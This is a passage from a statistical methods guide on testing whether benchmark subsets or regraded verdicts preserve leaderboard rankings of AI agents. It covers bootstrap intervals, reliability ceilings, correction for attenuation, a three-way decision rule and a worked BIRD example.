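The software should take the scores as input rather than the printed ranks, so that tied agents get mid-ranks. The share of correctly ordered pairs is easier to interpret than either coefficient, but it needs a rule for ties. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks built by language models, leaves out pairs that tie in the reference ranking and counts any other tie as an error.

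The next step is to check how the agreement between the subset and the full benchmark depends on the gap between two agents' scores. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) did this for small subsets of question-and-answer benchmarks in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* For two models 2 points apart on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark, no method they tested for choosing 10 questions ranked the models correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even random subsets were right more than 90% of the time.

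Yauney and colleagues summarize each subset by the smallest gap at which it orders at least 80% of pairs correctly. Anyone choosing between two agents can compare that figure with the gap between those agents. When they compared models with 8 billion parameters on 25 questions, 51% of the pairs were too close for the subset to order reliably.

### 5. Resample tasks and agents

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, describe three ways to bootstrap a table like this. Their rows are systems that write summaries, their columns are the texts to summarize, and the two tables hold automatic and human scores. For agents and tasks, the methods are:

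- **Tasks only.** Draw m columns with replacement and keep every agent. The interval applies to the same agents on new tasks of the same kind.
- **Agents only.** Draw n rows with replacement and keep every task. The interval applies to new agents on the same tasks.
- **Both.** Draw rows and columns. The interval applies to new agents on new tasks.

For each draw of agents, recompute ρ using the same draw for both rankings. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the values form the interval for ρ. If many agents are related, draw whole families instead of single agents.

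To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split three datasets in half by both system and text. They calculated an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half.

| Method | How often the 95% interval contained the other half's correlation |
|---|---|
| Tasks only | 58–70% |
| Agents only | 76–81% |
| Fisher's formula | 72–87% |
| Both | 82–98% |

The other half's correlation is also noisy, so even an exact 95% interval for the true value would contain that correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both agents and tasks is somewhat cautious. Resampling only the tasks gives intervals that are much too narrow for claims about new agents, but it's the right method for choosing among the agents already on the list.

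Resampled correlations tend to be lower than the observed one because the scores already contain sampling noise and the bootstrap adds more. The observed ρ may therefore lie near the top of its bootstrap interval.

### 6. Compare with random changes

For a chosen subset, draw a few hundred random subsets of the same size and count how many reproduce the full benchmark's ranking at least as well. Yauney and colleagues found random sampling competitive with the specialized selection methods once subsets had about 250 questions.

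To test a correction, change verdicts at random, as Dong and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified, but keep the number of changes on each task fixed. Then check whether the ρ from the real correction is lower than the ρ values from the random changes.

If you used past results to choose the subset, test it on held-out agents, preferably later entries or entries with a new scaffold, as Ndzomga did.

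### 7. Work out the ceiling

Two noisy rankings rarely agree perfectly, even if they share the same true order. The ceiling is the expected correlation between two noisy rankings that do share it.

Suppose an agent's score on each of two sets of tasks is its true score plus an error, and the errors on the two sets are unrelated. The errors then add to the variance of both sets of scores but not to their covariance. If r* is the correlation between the true scores and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets, the observed correlation is about

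r = r* √(R₁R₂)

When the true scores agree perfectly, r* is 1 and the ceiling is √(R₁R₂). Two rankings that each have a reliability of 0.7 should correlate at about √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7. A minimum of 0.85 would usually reject them even though nothing about the agents had changed.

**Estimating reliability.** Split the tasks at random into two halves, score every agent on each half, and correlate the two lists of scores. Repeat this for many splits and average the results. The average, r_h, is the reliability of a test with half the tasks. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the full length:

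R = 2r_h / (1 + r_h)

The formula follows from the definition of reliability. If σ² is the variance of the true scores and e² is the error variance on the full set, the error variance on half the tasks is 2e². So r_h = σ²/(σ² + 2e²) and R = σ²/(σ² + e²), and eliminating e² gives R = 2r_h/(1 + r_h). For example, if r_h = 0.54, then R = 1.08/1.54 = 0.70.

For a test with K times as many tasks,

R_K = KR / (1 + (K − 1)R)

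Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many tasks. If 500 tasks have a reliability of 0.9, a random subset of 100 has a reliability of 0.18/0.28 = 0.64.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text in the prompt changed language models' accuracy on each question, and found that these changes were almost uncorrelated between models. It used the formulas above to rule out noise as an explanation. On MMLU-Pro, every model's reliability was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

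**Shared errors.** The formula √(R₁R₂) assumes that the two rankings have separate errors. When they share tasks or runs, the ceiling is higher.

| Comparison | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Two separate sets of tasks | √(R₁R₂) |
| A random subset and its full set | √(R_subset / R_full) |
| The same tasks with new runs | The correlation between two rounds of runs with the original grading |
| The same runs with new grading | 1 |

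In the example above, the 100-task subset should correlate with the full 500 at about 0.85, and with the 400 tasks left out at about 0.75. When only the grading changes, any disagreement comes from the changed verdicts, so the random changes from step 6 are the better comparison.

**Correcting for unreliability.** Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂) gives an estimate of r*. If two rankings each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.56, the estimate is 0.56/0.7 = 0.8.

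This correction can produce large errors when the reliabilities are low or uncertain. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to classify. In 70 of 100 image classes, it gave impossible correlations beyond ±1, the largest about 24,000. In most of their simulations with 20 or 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, standard versions of the correction had larger errors than the uncorrected value. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. Most leaderboard comparisons have fewer than 50 agents, so it's safer to report the uncorrected ρ next to its ceiling.

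A correction comparison must also avoid shared errors. Li and Ni avoided them by taking their two measures from different training runs. With a table of tasks, one can correlate the old verdicts on one half of the tasks with the new verdicts on the other half. If that correlation is 0.50, and the split-half correlations are 0.50 for the old verdicts and 0.60 for the new ones, the estimate of r* is 0.50/√(0.50 × 0.60) = 0.91. The calculation doesn't need the Spearman–Brown formula because all three correlations come from half the tasks.

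*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 random splits and notes that the Spearman–Brown formula and the ceiling are only approximate for rank correlations.

**Finding the ceiling by resampling.** Resampling avoids these formulas and works directly with τ. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a tool that finds questions on a given topic across more than 20 benchmark suites. They tested whether eight models ranked the same on the k questions it found as on an established benchmark for the topic. They made three comparisons, averaging each over 50 random draws:

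| Name | Rankings compared |
|---|---|
| τ_ret | The k questions found, and k random questions from the benchmark |
| τ_gold | The whole benchmark, and k random questions from it |
| τ_sanity | Two random sets of k questions from the benchmark |

τ_gold was the ceiling, and τ_gold − τ_ret measured the disagreement. τ_ret was close to the ceiling on some topics but near zero or negative on others. Where it was that low, the small sample doesn't fully explain why the models ranked differently on the retrieved questions.

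τ_sanity is a fairer ceiling, because it compares two small sets, as τ_ret does. τ_gold compares a small set with a large one that contains it. Diddee and colleagues used τ_sanity as a check and found it fairly close to τ_gold on most topics. They also drew a separate random sample for each model, so differences in difficulty between the samples lowered both ceilings. Anyone copying the method should draw one sample and use it for every agent.

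### 8. Apply a three-way rule

Compare the interval from step 5 with the limit from step 2:

- If the lower end is above the limit, the ranking is preserved.
- If the upper end is below the limit, the ranking is not preserved.
- Otherwise, the result is undecided.

The result for the planning track of the industrial-agent competition is undecided under the 0.85 limit from *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, because its interval of 0.35 to 0.87 includes that limit.

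The rule is hard to meet on small leaderboards. By Bonett and Wright's formula, an observed ρ of 0.95 clears a limit of 0.9 only if there are about 47 agents or more. If the ceiling is below the limit, "not preserved" may mean only that the benchmark has too few tasks or runs, and testers should add more before drawing any conclusion about the agents.

### 9. Leave cases out

Recomputing the correlation without each agent in turn, and without each group of related tasks in turn, shows whether a high value depends on a few agents or tasks. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) did this in *RehearsalBench* and set their criteria in advance. In their benchmark, language models forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff. They compared how 12 models ranked on these forecasts with how the same models ranked on 33 changes at real organizations.

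They fixed these criteria on 29 October 2026, the day before the main benchmark runs began:

| Criterion | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | at least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest ρ without one source of real changes | at least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest ρ without one model | at least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Test of whether the models differ on the real changes | p below 0.2 | p = 0.07 |

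The rankings met all five criteria, and Siddiqui and Perera concluded that the rankings agree. Their criterion for the interval required only that it exclude zero. Under the three-way rule with a limit of 0.6, however, the result is undecided, because the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92 and so contains 0.6.

The resampling drew from the real changes and kept the 12 models fixed. Bonett and Wright's formula, which treats the models as the sample, gives an interval of 0.67 to 0.98 instead, and the ranking would count as preserved. Because the choice of method can change the conclusion, the resampling method belongs in the plan from step 2.

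The drop to 0.73 came from leaving out two of the 33 changes, both at one US bank. Σd² rose from about 23 to about 77. Several models in the middle of the table had nearly equal scores on the real changes, so small differences changed their order. The bank's call records had also helped validate the simulator behind the benchmark, which makes these two changes less independent of it than the others.

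Siddiqui and Perera chose the final set of 33 changes on 2 November, when they already had the benchmark results. They also excluded 29 combinations of model and change because the model seemed to know the outcome, so the models didn't all face the same cases. To compensate, they scored each forecast relative to a forecast of no change, which only roughly adjusts for differences in difficulty.

### The steps applied to BIRD

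Jin and colleagues published each agent's score and number of changed verdicts on the 100 BIRD questions, but they discuss individual questions only for CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B. The table shows how fully the original and corrected rankings can be compared using those figures.

| Step | From the published figures | With every agent's result on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | Yes, the same 100 questions for all 16 agents | |
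| ρ and τ-b | 0.32 and 0.22 | |
| Winner or leading group | Scores only (CHESS and GenaSQL tie at 81%) | Paired differences and tiers |
| Resampling agents | Yes (Fisher's interval is −0.22 to 0.71) | |
| Resampling questions | No | Yes |
| Random verdict changes | Roughly, from average rates (expected ρ about 0.45) | Yes, with the changes per question held fixed |
| Ceiling | No | Partly, from split halves; a full answer needs a second run on the original questions |
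| Leaving cases out | Agents only (ρ is 0.17 without SFT CodeS-15B) | Questions too |

Held-out agents aren't needed here, because Jin and colleagues drew the questions at random. They didn't set a limit, and it is too late for one chosen now to count as a prediction. The interval for the agents gives "not preserved" with a limit of 0.8 and "undecided" with a limit of 0.6.

The missing data would take up little space, because two tables of 16 rows and 100 columns hold only 3,200 verdicts, each a 0 or a 1.

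### What a paper should report

- The decision the ranking serves, the limit, and the date the authors fixed it.
- The number of agents, how many share a model or scaffold, and the number of tasks and of runs per task.
- Every agent's result on every task, for both rankings.
- ρ and τ-b, the treatment of ties, and an interval that states what the authors resampled.
- The ceiling, and the agreement that random subsets or random verdict changes produce.
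- Any change in the winner or leading group, the largest change in rank, and the lowest ρ after leaving cases out.
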